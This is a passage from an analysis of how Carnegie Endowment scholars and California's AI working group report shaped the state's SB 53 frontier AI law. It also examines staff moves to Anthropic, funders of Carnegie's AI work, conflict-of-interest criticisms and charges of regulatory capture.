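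The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed SB 53, also quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on company size, pointing out that a small company can build a dangerous model. The working group had indeed advised against such thresholds, but legislators kept the revenue threshold. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that SB 53 put the group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. Both sides evidently treated the report as authoritative, but legislators still dropped the audits, one of its more demanding ideas.

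Singer also had reservations about the law. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), he and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, also of Carnegie, noted that it sets a high bar for reportable incidents, mostly those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. They warned that governments might learn less as a result, although companies would have less to do.

California later revived outside assessment in a milder, voluntary form with SB 813, which sets up independent organizations to assess AI systems. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, credited the governor's panel with the idea in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

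### Did Karnofsky's paper influence SB 53?

SB 53 contains many elements of an if-then commitment. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what protections it applies, and it must then follow that framework. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This partly answers the objection that companies can rewrite their promises, since they must now disclose the changes. But the state does not choose the thresholds or order a pause when protections are missing.

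Karnofsky had recommended something close to this in his September 2024 paper, which advised policymakers to encourage companies to write their own commitments because it was too early to prescribe particular ones. But legislators could have taken the idea directly from the companies, which would be a simpler explanation for the resemblance. The law's findings state that the major developers already had safety frameworks, and Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalize existing practice. None of the 43 footnotes in the committee's analysis cites Karnofsky.

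No official mentions Karnofsky's paper in the California record, so it does not reach even the first step of the four-step scale. The idea itself became part of a statute. Karnofsky may have contributed to that through his work on company policies in 2023, but that influence would be his own, not the Carnegie paper's.

### Did the California report change the outcome?

The California report easily reaches the third step, adoption with credit. The law's findings say that the working group "has recommended sound principles" and cite the report as evidence that AI's capabilities are advancing. The California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), also says the law builds on the report. Newsom had an obvious motive to praise a report he commissioned, but the copied sentences are good evidence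 regardless. Cuéllar and his co-leads were more restrained, saying that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

The fourth step, a changed outcome, is harder to show, because much of SB 53 had other sources. SB 1047 already included safety protocols, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Some of the report's authors had earlier recommended incident reporting through a federal advisory committee. In New York, where Newsom's group had no official role, legislators passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California's legislature would probably have passed a similar bill without the report. The report's distinctive contributions may be smaller, such as the criteria for reviewing thresholds. The committee also noted that SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new model,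 which the working group had recommended and the New York bill lacked.

The better argument for influence is that the report helped persuade Newsom to sign SB 53. He vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence, commissioned the report, and signed SB 53 after its sponsor, Wiener, had used the report. Wiener thanked him for convening the group and for helping to refine the legislation. However, Newsom had also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, and SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. Something else must have made the new bill acceptable, and its lighter burden on companies is a strong candidate. It has no state board, no ban on releasing dangerous models, and much smaller penalties. The report may still have given Newsom the political cover to sign, and testimony from his staff could show whether it did.

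Even if the report was decisive, Carnegie's share of the credit would be uncertain. Its scholars had a substantial role, holding one of the three leadership positions and one of the two lead writing positions, but the published report does not show who proposed which recommendation.

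## Staff moves, funding and criticism of think-tank influence

Karnofsky and Cuéllar, the Carnegie figures closest to the two ideas behind California's law, both later took jobs at Anthropic, which had supported the law. Critics of think tanks often point to facts like these, which can indicate a tie or a conflict of interest. A tie is any connection between an adviser and an interested party, such as an old job, a grant or a marriage. A conflict of interest exists when the adviser, or someone close to them, stands to gain or lose from the advice. Neither shows that the advice changed, and showing that would require evidence such as a draft that a donor had altered or an email asking for a particular finding.

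### Moves between Carnegie and government

William Burns stepped down as Carnegie's president in 2021 to run the CIA. The move was prominent but had little to do with AI policy, because he was a career diplomat.

Matthew O'Shaughnessy's move was much less prominent, but it did concern AI. O'Shaughnessy, who has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, became a visiting fellow in Carnegie's technology program in July 2022, according to his CV. An undated OECD page lists him as an AI policy fellow in the State Department's human rights bureau and a member of three OECD expert groups, on AI incidents, on risk and accountability, and on privacy. He probably went to the State Department after Carnegie, since the CV appears to be from early 2023 and lists Carnegie as his current employer. Neither document connects him to a particular decision.

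Hadrien Pouget, who studied the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying technical standards, has also left the Carnegie Endowment, according to its *Hadrien Pouget* page. Searches turned up no government post for him.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins moved in the other direction, from government to Carnegie. He advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on AI, semiconductors and export controls from 2023 to 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Alasdair Phillips-Robins* page, and is now a fellow in Carnegie's technology program. He still writes about chips, and has argued that export rules should aim to keep America's total computing power ahead instead of keeping the chips sold to China a generation behind. Carnegie can't take credit for any influence he had on those rules while he was in government, but it gained a scholar who has seen how officials make them.

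Steve Feldstein also came from government. According to his CV (Feldstein, 2023), he held a political appointment at the State Department and the U.S. Agency for International Development from 2011 to 2017, before he published his index of AI surveillance.

Avril Haines is the most senior of the former officials. On June 11, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment announced that she would become president on September 28. She was Director of National Intelligence from 2021 to 2025, when Burns was at the CIA, and had earlier been the CIA's deputy director. Her career has been in national security and law, so her appointment is not an AI policy move like Phillips-Robins's, though she will lead an institution that does a lot of AI work.

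### Karnofsky's nine months at Carnegie

Karnofsky joined Carnegie in April 2024 from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a large funder of AI risk research that he had co-founded. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that he no longer took much part in choosing grants and wanted to end confusion about this, especially because he is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. He planned to stay on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for a time.

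Karnofsky chose Carnegie partly because its network was well outside his own and he expected it to give him a wider audience. Another reason was that Cuéllar already took seriously what Karnofsky considered the biggest risks from AI. Karnofsky also mentioned Sheehan's work on China, which he thought especially important.

One reader replied that Karnofsky's conflict of interest seemed more alarming if he was going to influence national policy, since few people stood to lose more money from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky agreed that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away." His wife did not plan to sell all her shares. He wrote that this was her decision and that the shares carried voting rights that mattered for how the company was run. Selling them would not have made him impartial, because he would still be married to the company's president. Another commenter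 quoted Karnofsky's earlier disclosure that he also had a financial interest in OpenAI through his wife.

Karnofsky said in his defense that almost everything he advocated would lower the shares' value if it had any effect, and that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him. He told readers to decide for themselves how much the conflict mattered.

In January 2025, a month after his second Carnegie paper on if-then commitments, Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that the company had not announced the hire. They noted that he had once been Dario Amodei's roommate and had served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

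The conflict of interest is therefore beyond dispute, but it is much less clear whether it changed his advice. He had been promoting the same framework since 2023, so the job at Carnegie did not give him the idea. His marriage could still have influenced him, since he was already married by then. Any AI company would have disliked some of his advice, such as his view that regulation should end up stricter than companies' own rules. But the escape clause he suggested would suit both Anthropic and its competitors.

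### Cuéllar's path to Anthropic

On January 15, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment announced that Cuéllar would step down as president in July and return to Stanford University to lead a research center and a scholarship program. The announcement did not mention Anthropic.

Six days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that Cuéllar had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects members of Anthropic's board and advises the company on the benefits and risks of AI. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose new trustees in consultation with the company. Cuéllar was still president of Carnegie, which Anthropic mentioned in the announcement, and he held both positions until he left Carnegie in July.

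In August, Anthropic named him its first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments around the world. According to Anthropic, he left the Trust to take the job. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* noted that he reports to Daniela Amodei. He is joining at a difficult time. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic had sued.

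Cuéllar co-led the working group behind the California report, which came out in June 2025, seven months before he joined the Trust and more than a year before he took a salaried job at Anthropic. The report was therefore not the work of an Anthropic official. Nothing on the public record suggests that he shaped his advice in the hope of a later job, though a strict critic could raise that possibility.

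The six months in which he held both positions are more open to criticism. A trustee owns no shares in the company but has a duty toward its mission, and Carnegie's scholars were writing about companies like Anthropic throughout that period. Anthropic's announcement describes no arrangement for keeping the two roles apart. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, which limited what a president could have done, and there is no sign that he altered a scholar's work.

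### Who pays for the AI work

Carnegie's AI funding comes from foundations, wealthy individuals and technology companies. The largest grants clearly linked to one scholar fund Sheehan's project on international AI governance. Open Philanthropy recommended the first grant, $597,717 over two years, and awarded it in March 2022. The second, $443,732 over two years, followed in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) page. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who also provide most of Open Philanthropy's money.

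The table's 2025 figures come from Good Ventures and from the Packard Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* page. The figures for fiscal 2024, which ended in June 2024, come from Carnegie's annual report. The last column compares each sum with Carnegie's fiscal 2024 operating expenses of $49.9 million, with two-year grants split evenly between the years.

| Funder and year | Amount | Purpose | Share of a year's spending |
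|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2022 | $597,717 over two years | Sheehan's project on international AI governance | 0.6% |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $443,732 over two years | Sheehan's project, including frontier AI companies | 0.4% |
| Packard Foundation, 2025 | $200,000 over one year | AI's benefits and risks for democracy | 0.4% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, fiscal 2024 | $1 million | AI policy projects and dialogues | 2% |
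| Google, fiscal 2024 | $550,000 to $999,999 | Technology program and corporate membership | 1.1% to 2% |
| OpenAI, fiscal 2024 | $100,000 to $249,999 | Technology program | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2024 | $25,000 to $99,999 | Corporate membership | 0.2% at most |

Carnegie's budget grew to about $55.8 million in 2025, according to Impala's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* profile, so the 2025 grants are slightly smaller shares of the budget than the table suggests. Anthropic is not among the donors for fiscal 2024. An undated donor list for Carnegie's *Technology and International Affairs Program* includes Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter, and the last two names suggest that the list is several years old.

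Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supported a Carnegie dialogue on AI between American and Chinese participants. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave Carnegie between $1 million and $2 million in fiscal 2024, partly for its technology program. In January 2026, Cuéllar was chair of Hewlett's board while also running Carnegie.

Carnegie could withstand the loss of any one of these donors, but a single project may depend on one funder more than the percentages show. About $300,000 a year is negligible for Carnegie but could be most of a small research team's budget. Carnegie's financial statements combine all its programs, so outsiders can't tell how much any project relies on one donor.

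### Do funders choose the questions?

A funder can influence research by choosing which subjects to pay for, even if it never edits a draft. The 2025 grant for Sheehan's project is a mild example, because Open Philanthropy had requested proposals on responsible AI governance before it chose Carnegie. About 94 percent of the $54.6 million that donors gave Carnegie in fiscal 2024 was restricted in some way, although accountants apply that term to gifts for the endowment and for whole programs as well as to narrow projects.

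The Carnegie Endowment's written policy, set out on its *Support Carnegie* page, bars donors from approving drafts, choosing who takes part in a project or influencing its findings. It also rules out gifts with a quid pro quo attached. Carnegie publishes an annual list of donors by size of gift, with rare exceptions for donors who ask to stay anonymous.

If Carnegie follows this policy, the policy protects a project's conclusions, but donors can still influence the choice of subject. Diverse funding better protects that choice. Packard paid for work on democracy, while Open Philanthropy's grants came from its budget for potential risks from advanced AI. The donors in fiscal 2024 also included the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded, and Stand Together Trust, part of Charles Koch's network. Carnegie's endowment provided $17.3 million for operations, about a third of what the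 organization spent.

Sheehan was studying Chinese AI before Carnegie hired him, so Open Philanthropy may have paid for more of the work he already wanted to do. If so, the grants would still matter because they increased the amount of work on his subject, though without changing his views.

### Shared donors and careers

Critics have made the more serious charge that one circle of donors pays for both the advice and some of the officials who receive it. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Three senators helping to lead the Senate's work on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had such a fellow, and Senator Richard Blumenthal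 had one who had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared the fellows would turn Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules on present harms. Lazzaro's account does not name Carnegie.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows some of these arrangements by letting universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government while still paying them. In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked four agencies how they were using it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he objected that agencies did not have to report these loans to the government's personnel office, and he named Schmidt and Moskovitz as backers of staff in the Biden administration. Both men's philanthropies have also supported Carnegie's AI work, but Cruz's complaint was about staff inside federal agencies, and he did not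 accuse Carnegie of placing any.

Cruz next targeted a British research group, the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the group should have registered as a foreign agent. His evidence of its influence included several citations of the group in a federal guide on the misuse of AI models. Those citations reach the second step of the four-step scale. They show that officials used the group's research, but fall far short of showing that a foreign government was behind it.

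The best-documented case concerns Jason Matheny, who founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and then worked in the Biden White House. Records released under the Freedom of Information Act and used in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, under the 1970 act to help write AI policy. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep.

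These ties are real, and CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more heavily than Carnegie ever has. But the documents weaken the charge in one respect, because they show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary and benefits. Anthropic made its request in 2025, years after the first controls, so the request is poor evidence of why officials adopted them. The Examiner acknowledged that the ties did not prove donors had dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

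Buchanan replied that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains fellows and places them in Washington, has defended itself in similar terms. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have a stake. Horizon answered that policymakers badly need technical talent, that its donors and fellows have varied politics, and that host offices direct the fellows' work. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. The article names Heritage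 and RAND among the think tanks that have hosted Horizon fellows, but not Carnegie.

The need for expertise is real, and O'Shaughnessy's engineering doctorate would be useful in a bureau of human rights specialists. But experts who share funders may also share blind spots, so expertise alone doesn't resolve the worry about a narrow range of advice. Open Philanthropy's grantees do differ on China. Buchanan, who came from CSET, helped restrict China's access to chips, while Sheehan has proposed that the United States and China exchange methods for testing AI models. But they share the belief that advanced AI deserves this much attention, and a skeptic who thinks the danger is overblown would have trouble getting a grant for potential risks from advanced AI.

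### Do safety rules favor established firms?

The last criticism is about who benefits from the advice. On October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. The Decoder reported that Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. According to Fortune (2026), he repeated the charge in August 2026, arguing that Anthropic wanted rules so strict that only it could easily comply.

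Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing". He said the company would have preferred a national standard but backed SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He also said simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry. Dario Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quoted him as saying that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics" and that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing.

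Sacks's argument is weak when applied to SB 53's effect on startups, since the revenue threshold spares them most of the law's duties. It is stronger for large competitors, because a law requiring a safety framework will cost less to obey for a company that already publishes one than for a rival starting from nothing. Even so, a rule's benefit to Anthropic doesn't show that Anthropic supported it for that reason, or that the rule is bad.

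Sacks named Anthropic, not Carnegie or the California working group. Following the group's advice against thresholds based on company size would have given small companies less protection than the law does.
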